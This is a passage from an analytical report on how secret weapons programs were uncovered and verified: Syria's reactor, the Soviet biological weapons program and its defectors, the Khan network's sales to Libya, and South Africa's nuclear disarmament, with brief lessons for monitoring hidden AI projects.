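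The silence before the strike may have been meant to protect the source. If Syria had learned of the photographs, it could have looked for the leak among the few people able to take or keep pictures of the reactor vessel. By April 2008, however, the United States was willing to show some of the photographs to reporters. Syria already knew by then that someone had discovered the reactor, so publishing them was probably less risky.

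The American officials gave a different reason for the seven months of silence after the strike. They feared that public confirmation would pressure Assad to retaliate against Israel and might start a wider war. Syria did not retaliate, which is consistent with their reasoning but does not prove it. The officials had briefed 22 members of Congress in the autumn of 2007, but other members complained about a "veil of secrecy" when the story came out, according to the Washington Times (2008). The officials also acknowledged timing the disclosure partly to pressure North Korea in nuclear talks.

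Secrecy also had advantages before the strike. Washington had considered combining diplomacy with the threat of force to get the reactor dismantled, but Israel regarded a Syrian nuclear capability as a threat to its existence and was unwilling to wait. An IAEA request would have warned Syria, which could have brought in air defenses or hurried to load the fuel. Bombing the reactor once it was running would have risked spreading radioactive material.

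Publicity can also harm the rules it is meant to enforce. Carnegie and Carson argue in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* that exposing violations makes cheating look more common and other states feel more threatened. A government that hears about a neighbor's secret reactor may decide to build its own.

These are better arguments against a public announcement than against telling the IAEA in confidence. But confidentiality has limits, because enforcement goes through the IAEA's 35-country Board, and any member might warn the accused. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that sharing intelligence creates risks for both intelligence agencies and inspectors, but considers it critical to effective verification. Sharing also gives the governments that supply the intelligence some influence over whom the inspectors investigate.

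Israel's strike stopped the reactor, but the uranium stayed outside safeguards for almost 19 years. Israeli officials told Axios that for two years they had been closely watching "Site 99", a store of material from the Al Kibar project (*Scoop*, 2026). If this was the store that Syria disclosed in July 2026, Israel had known about it well before Syria notified the IAEA.

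## Insiders: the defectors from Biopreparat

Analysts could tell from photographs taken inside Al Kibar that the building was a reactor, but photographs from inside a Soviet germ weapons laboratory would have been less conclusive. They would have shown fermenters, animal cages and people in protective suits, which a large vaccine institute also has. Outsiders could learn what such a laboratory was for only from someone who had worked there. The Soviet program violated the Biological Weapons Convention from the day the treaty took effect in March 1975, but no senior scientist from it reached the West until October 1989.

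### A civilian front

*The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014) summarizes a long history of the program by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. The Soviet military had worked on germ weapons since about 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before Moscow signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion that would apply the new methods of genetic engineering to weapons. Much of this work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organization that the government set up in 1973 or 1974. Estimates of its staff range from 30,000 to 40,000. Biopreparat and the ministries of defense, health and agriculture together had 40 to 50 facilities for the program, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea.

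Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, writes that the program was kept more secret than nuclear weapons because the treaty had made it illegal. The KGB told scientists in briefings that the United States was secretly doing the same work, although President Nixon had ended the American program in 1969. Even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about top-level decisions, including orders to plan for the weapons' use in war. They learned of such matters mostly by talking with military colleagues.

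Satellites could detect little of the program. Biological work produces no equivalent of a reactor's heat or krypton-85, and at least seven of the production plants would have started making weapons agents only on orders, in expectation of a major war. The more telling signs were indoors, where Western visitors eventually saw aerosol test chambers and safety equipment far beyond what the stated work required.

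Even so, Western governments had suspicions. Some of the earliest evidence came from Soviet prisoners of war, whom German intelligence officers questioned about germ weapons during the Second World War. Two of those officers passed the results to the Americans in 1945. Zilinskas says that some of the information was wrong but much of it was useful. In the 1970s, the American press named several Soviet cities with suspected biological weapons sites, including Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals now called Yekaterinburg.

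### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April and May 1979 anthrax killed at least 64 people in Sverdlovsk. That October a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt carried a vague report of a germ accident, and early in 1980 it described an explosion at a military site and about a thousand deaths. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) reproduces many of the American intelligence reports that followed. An émigré whose account reached the CIA in October 1979 put the deaths at 40 to 60, much closer to the truth than the newspaper's figure. Analysts went back to satellite images and intercepted communications from the spring of 1979 and found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military installation, Compound 19. The Soviet defense minister had also visited the city.

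When the American embassy asked for an explanation in March 1980, Soviet officials said people had eaten meat from infected animals. This was plausible, since anthrax was common among livestock in the region. American analysts thought spores had escaped from Compound 19, but they believed that anyone who inhaled spores would fall ill within days. Because people had kept dying for almost two months, the analysts assumed that the later victims had eaten meat from animals the spores had infected.

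Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against biological weapons, reviewed the evidence for the CIA in 1980 and was skeptical. Much of it was secondhand reports from Soviet doctors, which contained no sign of the intestinal anthrax that the American theory predicted. An American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual.

Meselson met some of the Soviet physicians in Moscow in 1986 and helped arrange for three officials to speak in the United States in April 1988. They said that 96 people had fallen ill, 79 of them with intestinal anthrax, and showed autopsy photographs of damaged intestines. In *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson (1988) called their account "plausible and consistent" with earlier outbreaks. The Federation of American Scientists, which published his article, called the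 American evidence "largely discredited".

Matthew Meselson had some reason to doubt the US government's account of the Sverdlovsk outbreak. The government had also accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and his own research had helped discredit that charge. It kept most of its Sverdlovsk evidence secret, so outside scientists couldn't check it. But anyone could see a weakness in the Soviet claim that tainted meat had caused the outbreak. Only one of the 96 patients was a child, and about two-thirds were men, which was odd if families had shared the meat. Soviet officials explained that the head of the household got the largest portion.

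The tainted-meat story was also insider testimony, from doctors who had been in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. They spoke as Soviet officials, and nobody could visit the city to check their account.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979, said publicly in May 1992 that the military had caused the anthrax outbreak there. Meselson's team arrived in June. The KGB had confiscated many of the hospital records, but local pathologists had kept autopsy material, which showed damage in the center of the chest typical of inhaled anthrax. *New Evidence on the 1979 Soviet Anthrax Epidemic* (Meselson, 1993) reported this finding, which contradicted the account Meselson had defended five years earlier.

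The researchers also interviewed victims' families to map where each victim had lived and worked. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues found in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone running from the military compound to the southern edge of the city. Farther south, livestock had died of anthrax along the same line. The zone matched the direction of the wind on 2 April, two days before the first patients entered the hospital. Tainted meat was very unlikely to have produced that pattern. One co-author, Olga Yampolskaya, had treated patients during the outbreak and taken part in the 1986 talks in Moscow.

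The study also corrected the American theory. Experiments from the 1950s had shown that inhaled spores can take weeks to cause illness, so inhalation could explain the late deaths without infected meat.

The size of the release is still disputed. Meselson thought that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, while the US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated up to 10 kilograms, at least ten thousand times as much. William Patrick, a veteran of the American weapons program, said that he and other experts "hooted" at the lower figure. The difference matters because the treaty allows defensive research, and a defensive laboratory could plausibly release a gram by accident. The map showed that anthrax had escaped from a military site, but not what the military wanted it for.

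### What Pasechnik and Alibek revealed

Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in late October 1989. According to Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, he described a huge organization developing genetically engineered pathogens. His account suggested a program about ten times larger than Western governments had suspected.

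Kelly, a British microbiologist who joined all the later inspection visits, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that by the mid-1980s London and Washington already had an "impressive catalogue" of intelligence on the program. But their leaders paid attention only after Pasechnik defected. American intelligence reports from before his defection help explain why. In 1981 an American working group thought there was a "high probability" that the Soviets still had some anthrax for weapons, but only that it was "possible" they were still running a weapons program at Sverdlovsk, which was hardly enough for a president to confront Moscow.

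Soviet officials soon realized how much Pasechnik could reveal. Internal papers that Hoffman obtained show that by December 1989 senior officials had decided to keep saying the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. When the Foreign Ministry suggested exchanging some information with the Americans, Defense Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that doing so would contradict earlier claims that the country had never had biological weapons. The British and American ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990 (Leitenberg dates it to March). In August, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze was still telling his American counterpart, "We have no biological weapons."

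Kanatjan Alibekov, who now calls himself Ken Alibek, left for the United States in 1992. As Biopreparat's first deputy director, he knew more about the whole organization than Pasechnik did. He had helped receive the first Western inspection team in January 1991, and that December he visited former weapons sites in the United States with a Soviet delegation. He later wrote that the trip had convinced him that the United States had no secret program, although the KGB had told Soviet scientists that it did.

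British and American officials could check the two men's accounts against each other, against satellite images and other intelligence, and against what inspectors saw. According to Kelly, Pasechnik's information proved accurate at the sites the inspectors visited. This made Pasechnik's statements about other sites more credible. Alibek confirmed that the Soviet hosts had deceived the visitors in 1991. But the two men had worked for the same organization, so their agreement was weaker evidence about the military's own laboratories.

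Some of Alibek's later claims are less well supported. He wrote in his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, that the Soviet Union had prepared to put germ weapons on intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg says there is no evidence of such a warhead. He and Zilinskas could document only delivery systems for aircraft that could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. Alibek also said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an "industrial" scale, which supports the higher estimates of the Sverdlovsk release, but he had not worked there.

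His claims about missiles and military plants were further from his own work than his claims about Biopreparat. He also had a professional interest in the subject, since by 1998 he worked for Battelle, an American research contractor. Neither fact shows that he was wrong, but both are reasons to look for independent evidence.

### The visits of 1991

President Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to let British and American experts visit Biopreparat sites, and the governments spent months negotiating the terms. The Soviets knew in advance which four institutes the visitors would see, so they had time to clean them and prepare cover stories. The visitors had chosen the institutes because Pasechnik knew them well and could supply recent details.

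In Kelly's account of the January 1991 visits, the hosts at Obolensk, south of Moscow, kept the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some of the aerosol chambers, claiming that quarantine rules applied. They also resisted a close look at a chamber built for explosive tests. At Koltsovo, in Siberia, technical staff admitted that they were working on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, the hosts said that the test chambers were for agricultural projects and that the milling machines ground salt.

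The American scientists at Dimona had heard similar explanations, but they had no defector to tell them what the equipment was for. The visitors to Biopreparat in 1991 had a defector's account and knew enough to recognize a false answer. They still could not examine documents properly, and the hosts disputed their right to take samples. They left with stronger suspicions but without proof that would have forced Moscow to admit the program.

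In return, the Soviet delegation inspected four American sites in December. At Pine Bluff, Arkansas, it saw derelict equipment from the program Nixon had closed, and it claimed that the United States was keeping a weapons capability in reserve.

### The trilateral process

Yeltsin told President George H. W. Bush in early 1992 that the accusations were true, and in April he ordered Russia to comply with the treaty. But new defectors reported that work was continuing. On 14 September, Britain, the United States and Russia issued a joint statement that became the basis of the trilateral process. In it, Russia said it had ended offensive research, and it agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time. According to Leitenberg, Russia also committed to opening its military facilities.

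Yeltsin had also ordered an inquiry into Pasechnik's old institute. When it met in November 1992, the British and American observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators mostly watched. The inquiry concluded that nothing improper was going on, although the observers were deeply unhappy with the work they saw there.

In October 1993 and January 1994, British and American teams visited four Russian sites, including Obolensk again. At the other three, they found signs of past weapons work, including hardened production buildings and space for munitions-filling lines. But each round of visits covered only four sites, and at two of them, other suspect organizations shared the premises. Russia counted those organizations as separate sites, so the teams could enter them only by giving up visits elsewhere.

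Russian teams then visited three American sites, two of them owned by the drug company Pfizer, and one company in Britain. Pfizer feared losing commercial secrets and let the Russians in only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Its anger spread through the American drug industry and, Kelly says, contributed to Washington's rejection of the treaty's draft inspection protocol in 2001.

The talks broke down over the military laboratories, which Russia would not open. Britain and the United States gave confidential accounts of their own past programs, but the account Russia eventually gave fell well short of what they expected. The last communication was a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the United States never answered.

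### Why good testimony did not bring closure

The defectors had shown that the Soviet declarations were false. To verify that the program had ended, inspectors had to establish that no part of it survived anywhere in Russia. The defectors could describe what Biopreparat had done before they left, but not what the military was doing in 1995. Kelly calls Biopreparat the "periphery" of the program, and the defense ministry's laboratories were at its center.

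The Western governments also had little leverage. Inspectors in Iraq worked under Security Council resolutions, but Russia could veto any resolution against itself. When Bush met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, a few weeks after Pasechnik's defection, the future of Germany was more pressing, and Bush did not bring up the program. Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991 that Western leaders and officials asked the Soviet leadership to close it. They asked privately, and they wanted Gorbachev to survive politically.

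Neither Gorbachev nor Yeltsin forced the military to comply. Leitenberg says party documents prove that Gorbachev knew of the program while denying it, although the military also lied to him about it. Yeltsin promised to dismiss the officials in charge but left them in their posts.

Foreign aid gave outsiders more access than the inspections did. The United States and the European Union paid to convert Biopreparat and agriculture ministry facilities to civilian work, which let American and European staff see what the facilities were doing. Kazakhstan, newly independent, let an American team into the large anthrax plant at Stepnogorsk in 1995. Russia's three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014.

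### What insiders can and cannot provide

Insiders can explain what a building or machine is for, as the engineer who fled Iraq in 1991 did for the calutrons and Pasechnik did for Biopreparat's aerosol chambers. They can also tell inspectors which rooms to ask for and which excuses to expect. Such help is most valuable when the equipment also has peaceful uses, as AI hardware does, so employees could be important sources on a hidden AI project.

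Insiders who come forward on their own choose when to do it. Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees and operated for about 15 years before a director, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected. Nearly eight years passed between the decision to expand the program and the first reports of the Sverdlovsk accident, and another ten before Pasechnik confirmed what the program was for. The public got official confirmation in 1992. Intelligence services can try to recruit sources instead of waiting for them, as the CIA did with a scientist in Taiwan's nuclear program.

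Strict secrecy rules limit what any one person can reveal. Pasechnik and Alibek could describe research, equipment and colleagues in detail, but they had not attended the meetings where Soviet leaders decided what the weapons were for. An insider's information also goes out of date once he leaves, and his former employers know roughly what he can reveal.

Defectors may also want asylum, money or importance, and they may exaggerate to get them. The Iraqi defector known as Curveball invented much of his story about mobile germ laboratories. Checking an account against physical evidence is the best protection, but it is hardest in biology, where physical evidence is scarce.

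A government can also use an apparent insider to deceive a rival. After Nixon ended the American biological weapons program, the FBI and the US Army used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the program was continuing in secret. The White House learned of the operation only in early 1971, and the operation ended by the middle of that year. Leitenberg, who interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that the false reports did not influence the Soviet decision to violate the treaty.

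## Purchases and shipments: the Khan network and Libya

Libya had few of the engineers and factories that a nuclear weapons program needs, so it tried to buy a program abroad. Its purchases left evidence in foreign workshops, banks and ports, where Western intelligence agencies could reach it more easily than at a guarded site in Libya. By October 2003 the United States and Britain knew what Libya was buying, who was selling it and which ship was carrying some of it.

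The main seller was Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment program. In the 1970s he took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands to Pakistan and found foreign suppliers for the parts. He later used the same kind of network to sell the technology to other countries, including Iran and North Korea.

### Who did what

Khan provided the designs and, at first, used centrifuges from Pakistan. B.S.A. Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, handled the shipping and the money. According to The Washington Times (2004), Tahir began working with Khan in 1985, when he won a contract to supply air-conditioning equipment to Khan's laboratory. The network also sold ordinary equipment for oil drilling and water treatment, which helped disguise the nuclear deals.

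Other members made the equipment. Albright and Rietz, in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case*, count more than 50 key people. Friedrich Tinner, a Swiss engineer who had supplied Khan since the 1970s, made parts with his sons Urs and Marco. Gotthard Lerch, who had partners in South Africa, was responsible for the systems that feed uranium gas into the centrifuges and draw it off. A factory in Malaysia machined centrifuge parts. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists 13 countries where the network obtained or made goods for Libya, including Japan, Spain, Turkey and South Korea.

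Libya paid the network, and Tahir paid the manufacturers. A Swiss court heard evidence that the Tinners received 25.6 million Swiss francs, of which 22.5 million came from Tahir. Outsiders had trouble working out the total price even with sources in the network. *AQ Khan Redux* (2023), from the British defense institute RUSI, retells a story from the memoir of George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time. The CIA believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million, but the Libyans said they had thought the price was $200 million.

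### Why export controls did not show the whole

Libya's largest order was for 10,000 centrifuges of a model the IAEA calls the L-2. RUSI estimates that this required about 1 million parts, or roughly a hundred per machine. Export licensing officials review one item at a time, along with the buyer named on the application. A Swiss official might have seen an order for valves and a Malaysian official a crate of machined parts, but neither would have recognized a centrifuge plant from what they saw.

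The buyer named on the application could also be misleading. The network sent goods through Dubai, where traders could store and repackage them in free trade zones with little oversight. Libya ordered centrifuge equipment from Khan in 1991, but much of it stayed in storage in Dubai after the Security Council imposed an embargo on Libya in 1992. Iranian scientists told the IAEA that they had seen this equipment and received some of it. An analyst who had correctly traced the original order to Libya would still have been wrong about who ended up with the goods.

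Suppliers did not always know the customer either. In 1986, Libya used a middleman outside Khan's network to have engineers design four nuclear facilities. One was a pilot reprocessing plant that could recover about 10 kilograms of plutonium a year, just over one significant quantity. The IAEA later found some of the engineers. They had known the work was secret and the buildings had to suit a hot, dry climate, but nobody had told them who the client was. One government told the IAEA that it had never licensed the export of such technology to Libya.

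### Getting inside the network

During the 1990s, intelligence agencies picked up scattered signs that Khan was offering nuclear technology for sale. Tenet wrote that, starting in the late 1990s, the CIA gained access to the network through "a series of daring operations over several years" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2008)). By April 2000, British analysts had linked Khan to the supply of enrichment equipment to a Middle Eastern customer, probably Libya. By July 2002, they had concluded that his network was central to every part of Libya's nuclear weapons program. The agencies also identified banks and shipping companies that the network used. Each supplier they found led them to customers, who in turn led them to more suppliers.

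The Tinners became CIA sources, but accounts conflict about when. The New York Times reported in 2008 that the CIA had recruited Urs in 2000 and that he later persuaded his father and brother to join, according to Dawn's *Swiss family used to thwart N supplies, says NYT*. Friedrich told the Swiss court in 2012 that he had made the first contact himself. The family's $1 million contract with a CIA front company, Big Black River Technologies, is dated 18 June 2003. A Swiss parliamentary committee found that six CIA agents approached Marco three days later with what they said was a search warrant and won his cooperation then (Swissinfo).

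If the Tinner family began working for the CIA only in 2003, the agencies must have learned about Libya's orders from someone else or from intercepted communications. The family's usefulness is also hard to judge, because its members refused to tell the court much about that work. The judges thought the Tinners had cooperated mainly because they were afraid and needed money, at a time when Tahir was slow to pay them. Albright told Swissinfo that the family stopped only "because they got caught".

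### What watching gained and what it cost

Britain and the United States could have moved against the network earlier. They waited until 2003 because they wanted to know how far it extended and what other countries it was supplying. The wait gave them the names of more members, the routes of the money and goods, and enough detail about the Malaysian factory to follow its shipments. It also gave Khan time to make more deliveries. The IAEA's chronology shows what Libya received after April 2000, when British analysts had already made the connection to Khan:

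| Date | Delivery to Libya |
|---|---|
| September 2000 | Two L-2 centrifuges, and two small cylinders of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich |
| February 2001 | A large cylinder of the gas, which brought the total to about 2 tonnes |
| Late 2001 | A workshop of precision machine tools |
| Late 2001 or early 2002 | Documents on designing and making a nuclear weapon |
| From December 2002 | L-2 parts in large quantities |

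These deliveries did little harm in Libya itself, because it never got its centrifuges to enrich uranium. According to Dawn's summary of the New York Times report, the Tinners also helped the CIA sabotage equipment bound for Libya and Iran. Urs has said publicly that he sabotaged parts, but no court has confirmed it.

The weapon designs were a bigger risk because members of the network kept them as computer files, which anyone could copy. *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs* (Albright, 2008) reports that Swiss investigators found designs on the Tinners' computers for smaller, more sophisticated weapons than the one Libya had bought. Albright asks why the smugglers would have had these designs unless they had sold them or meant to. It is not publicly known who else received copies, or whether earlier action would have kept them from spreading.

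Secret sources also made it harder to prosecute the network's members. In November 2007, the Swiss government ordered the destruction of all the evidence seized from the Tinners, saying that the weapon plans might fall into the wrong hands. The Swiss parliament's oversight committee judged this disproportionate in its report *Fall Tinner* (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, 2009). The United States had suggested giving the plans to a nuclear-armed state, with continued access for Swiss prosecutors, but the Swiss government never considered this. Prosecutors rebuilt their case from copies that officials had missed or shared abroad. All three Tinners pleaded guilty and served no further time in prison. Albright and Rietz consider the CIA's recruitment of the family a success, but think cooperation between police and intelligence agencies works better against this trade in the long run.

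### The BBC China

By early 2003 British analysts were worried about how quickly Libya might progress with Khan's help. That autumn the agencies tracked a shipment of parts from the Malaysian factory to Dubai, where the network loaded it onto a German ship, the BBC China, bound for Tripoli.

After passing through the Suez Canal, the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy on 4 October 2003. According to one account that RUSI cites, American and Italian officials gave the captain the numbers of the containers they wanted. They unloaded five, and American military trucks took them to a guarded warehouse. The containers held thousands of centrifuge parts, which were the factory's fourth shipment.

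The two governments kept the seizure secret but confronted Libyan officials with it. The cargo helped protect their sources, because they could use it to show how much they knew without fully revealing how they had learned it. On 19 December Libya announced it was giving up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs. The public learned about Khan's role early in 2004. He confessed on Pakistani television on 4 February, and a week later President Bush described the network and the stopped ship in a speech (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says Libya Implementing WMD Pledge*).

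Libya began working on centrifuges in the early 1980s and revived the effort in 1995. The first strong leads on the revived program came in 1999 and 2000, and the seizure in October 2003 confirmed it. The program became public eleven weeks later. Much of the delay between the first leads and the seizure was deliberate.

### Before and after the disclosure

Libya's disclosure allowed an American commission to compare intelligence estimates with the program itself in 2005. President Bush had set up the commission to review intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. In its chapter on Libya, *Case Study*, the commission found that American agencies had a fairly accurate picture of Libya's nuclear equipment and material before December 2003. They knew about the uranium hexafluoride, had identified key people in the program, and had learned that Libya's weapon design came from Khan's network.

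The seizure added physical evidence, which the commission calls "definitive proof" that Libya was working on a secret enrichment program. But the cargo in the five containers could not show how well the rest of the program was going.

Libya then opened its sites and gave up its centrifuges, uranium hexafluoride and weapon design documents. Inspectors found that Libya first successfully tested a single centrifuge of the older L-1 model in October 2000. It then began installing groups of 9, 19 and 64 machines, but had completed none of them when it moved the equipment in April 2002 for security reasons. The L-2 shipments included no rotating parts, so Libya could not have assembled a working machine from them. The IAEA found no sign that anyone had worked on the weapon design and concluded that Libya lacked the ability to make the components.

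Libya also admitted to nuclear work at a site the IAEA already inspected. Between 1984 and 1990, its scientists irradiated several dozen small uranium targets in a declared research reactor and separated a little plutonium from some of them. As in Iraq, inspectors who visited the reactor had missed gram-scale work.

American analysts had greatly overestimated Libya's progress. Before 1999, according to the commission, they regarded Libya as an "inept bungler". In 1999, they estimated that Libya could have a bomb as early as 2015. In 2001, after reports of new purchases, they changed that to 2007. They were right to take the purchases seriously, but they gave too little weight to the weaknesses that had earlier made them skeptical. The commission says they often equated buying equipment with being able to use it. It attributes this partly to poor training and partly to the volume of intelligence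 about purchases that collectors were sending them.

Even with Libya's help, inspectors could not reconstruct everything. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2004) left several questions open, including where the uranium hexafluoride had come from. Four years later, the IAEA had established the cylinders' route but not their origin. The Arms Control Association reported that Libya gave prompt access to every location inspectors asked to see but could not always support its account with documents. Libya's first timeline left out its contacts with Khan before 1995. The IAEA learned of them in 2007 from members of the network, and Libya then acknowledged a first meeting in January 1984.

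The IAEA calls a statement "consistent" with its findings when it has enough information to confirm the statement, and "not inconsistent" when it has too little to confirm it but no credible information against it. The agency called Libya's account of the L-2 purchases "consistent" because inspectors could check it against payments, shipping papers and interviews. It called Libya's statement that it had done nothing with the weapon design only "not inconsistent".

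### Why Libya gave up the program

Some explanations attribute Libya's decision mainly to the seizure, and others mainly to diplomacy that had begun earlier. The commission calls the seizure a "critical factor". Hart and Kile, of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, note that people have cited several possible factors. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case*, an article in the CIA's journal, calls the renunciation "induced", a word that covers rewards as well as pressure.

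The process began before the seizure. Libya's leader, Muammar Qadhafi, had been trying to improve relations with the West since the late 1990s, largely for economic reasons. Some American political analysts had already suggested that giving up the weapons programs would be a natural next step for him, and by October 2003 Libya was in talks with Britain and the United States. The invasion of Iraq that spring may have led Qadhafi to move faster, and the commission adds that his program's poor progress may have made it easier to abandon.

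But Libya was still taking deliveries of centrifuge parts during the talks, and had not decided whether to admit everything. Qadhafi may have hoped to improve relations while keeping the program. That became much harder once his negotiators knew that the other side had the parts. The earlier diplomacy probably explains why Libya was willing to make a deal, and the seizure helps explain why the deal came so soon and covered the whole centrifuge program.

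### What purchases can show

A large order is good evidence of intent. Libya ordered 10,000 centrifuges, far more than it needed to run its one small research reactor, and the number indicated the size of the plant it wanted. Purchase records also identify suppliers, whom governments can stop or recruit. But the records are a poor guide to whether or how soon the buyer can make the equipment work.

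Estimates of Libya's chemical weapons had similar problems. American analysts estimated from production capacity and access to ingredients that Libya had up to about 100 tonnes of mustard agent, but Libya declared about 24. They also thought it had made about 1,000 aerial bombs for chemical weapons, but it had made more than 3,500 unfilled munitions.

Goods with civilian uses are harder to interpret than centrifuge parts. Around 2000, analysts saw Libya buying equipment that could be used in a biological weapons program, and most believed the country had at least a small one. Inspectors later found that all the suspect facilities they visited had legitimate civilian uses. The commission could not confirm that the program existed.

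This channel also provides less evidence as a country learns to make what it needs. Libya's machine workshop was meant to support the centrifuge program, and any part made there would have meant one fewer to order from abroad. Iraq finished its calutron magnets at home, and Syria made its own reactor fuel. RUSI notes that more information about centrifuges is now public and that more manufacturers can make high-quality parts with both civilian and nuclear uses, so a determined state may not need a supplier like Khan.

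Public trade data can help with scattered orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American nonprofit, and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies, a research group, spent two years testing whether machine learning could find suspicious nuclear trade in such data. NTI's *Signals in the Noise* reports that the software picked out 50 new leads from more than four million records. The two groups' methods found twice as many potentially high-risk companies and other entities as earlier manual work. During the project, the US government added at least ten of the entities they had identified to an export control list.

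Those ten listings suggest that the method can find traders whom a government also considers dangerous, but they aren't enough to determine how many of the other leads were innocent or how many smugglers the software missed. NTI acknowledges that trade data are much better for some countries than for others and that trade patterns differ between regions. The software also depends on what traders declare, so a shipment with a plausible false label and an ordinary-looking buyer could get through. A weapon design sent as a computer file would leave no shipping record.

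## Checking programs that were given up: South Africa, Taiwan and South Korea

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, took them apart, and destroyed most of the program's documents just before it told the world. The inspectors who went there in 1993 had to establish that it had not kept a bomb, or enough uranium to make one. They had much less to check against than inspectors later had in Libya, because Western intelligence agencies already had a fairly accurate picture of Libya's equipment when it renounced its nuclear program in 2003.

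Taiwan and South Korea agreed to stop their programs in the 1970s, under American pressure and before either had a bomb. Taiwan later resumed the work, and South Korean scientists secretly enriched uranium and experimented with plutonium, though on a tiny scale.

### South Africa's arsenal

South Africa announced a uranium enrichment project in 1970, and the next year its mining minister approved secret research on nuclear explosives, at first for use in mining. In 1974 the prime minister redirected the research toward a small nuclear deterrent, according to the IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993). *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, cites an American intelligence report that dates the start of the weapons program to 1973.

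South Africa's weapons program did not break the NPT, which the country had not joined. Its older safeguards agreements covered only a research reactor, some laboratory cells for radioactive material and a power station. Inspectors visited all three regularly and found no weapons work, because it was done elsewhere. The pilot enrichment plant at Pelindaba, near Pretoria, was not under safeguards, although its seven tall stacks were easy to see from public roads.

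That plant made highly enriched uranium from 1978 until 1990. South Africa completed its first device in November 1979 and five more by the end of 1989. It also made the uranium core and some other parts of a seventh. The devices were gun-type bombs, which fire one piece of uranium into another and do not need a nuclear test. *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme* (Kelley, 2020) describes a mainly political strategy. South Africa would first leave other countries unsure whether it had bombs, then reveal them to Washington to gain leverage, and finally test one underground.

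F. W. de Klerk became president in 1989 and soon ended the program. The war in Angola had reached a ceasefire, sanctions were hurting the economy, and apartheid seemed close to collapse. South Africa joined the NPT in July 1991. By 6 September, ten days before its new safeguards agreement took effect, it had melted down the last of the bomb uranium and returned it to the Atomic Energy Corporation (AEC), which ran the enrichment plants.

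The declaration that followed listed hundreds of kilograms of highly enriched uranium but did not mention bombs. South Africa did not have to mention them, since the agreement covered the material but not its history. Some inspectors guessed where the uranium had come from, but the IAEA kept its suspicions private. De Klerk told parliament about the arsenal on 24 March 1993.

### The sighting in the Kalahari

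Outsiders got their best early lead in 1977, when a Soviet reconnaissance satellite spotted drilling at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert. South Africa had drilled two test shafts there, 391 and 215 meters deep. It was planning a rehearsal that September with a device that contained no enriched uranium, because the enrichment plant had not yet made any. The Soviet Union alerted the United States, which raised the matter with South Africa. According to Kelley, a small aircraft, possibly the American ambassador's, then flew over the site. By the next evening the government had ordered everyone to leave. The staff dismantled the site overnight and buried much of the equipment in case foreigners came to inspect it.

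South Africa canceled the test after the discovery but continued the program, and it had its first bomb about two years later. The government blamed the AEC's scientists for poor security and gave bomb production to Armscor, the state arms company. Armscor built a new factory, Circle, inside a vehicle testing center. Like India after its 1995 warning, South Africa used the discovery to improve its concealment.

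The first strong lead on South Africa's weapons program came about three years after the 1974 decision, and by the 1980s most foreign analysts assumed that the program existed. South Africa did not officially confirm and fully disclose it until almost 16 years after that first lead, on a date de Klerk chose.

### Checking the uranium

The IAEA's General Conference, the annual meeting of its members, had asked in 1991 for a check that South Africa's declaration was complete. The main question was whether the pilot plant had made more highly enriched uranium than the AEC declared. Inspectors started with a material balance for uranium-235. An enrichment plant separates this isotope but does not create or destroy it, so over the plant's lifetime:

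uranium-235 in the feed = uranium-235 in the enriched product + uranium-235 in the depleted uranium + uranium-235 in losses and residues

If the AEC had hidden some of the enriched product, the right side would be too small. But a measurement error could have the same effect, because most of the uranium that enters such a plant leaves it as depleted uranium. Suppose a plant processes 500 tonnes of uranium and nearly all of it comes out depleted. If the operators record the uranium-235 content of the depleted uranium as 0.01 percentage points too low, about 50 kilograms of uranium-235, or two significant quantities, will seem to be missing.

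South Africa's enrichment method added to the uncertainty. The plant mixed uranium gas with large amounts of hydrogen and forced it through tiny holes. Some uranium was lost in chemical reactions specific to this gas mixture and the plant's materials. In 1992 the inspectors reported "apparent discrepancies" at the pilot plant and at a larger plant for reactor fuel.

They made four more visits over the following year. With AEC officials, they went back through the records of particular periods of operation and shutdown, and the explanations they obtained substantially reduced the discrepancy at the pilot plant.

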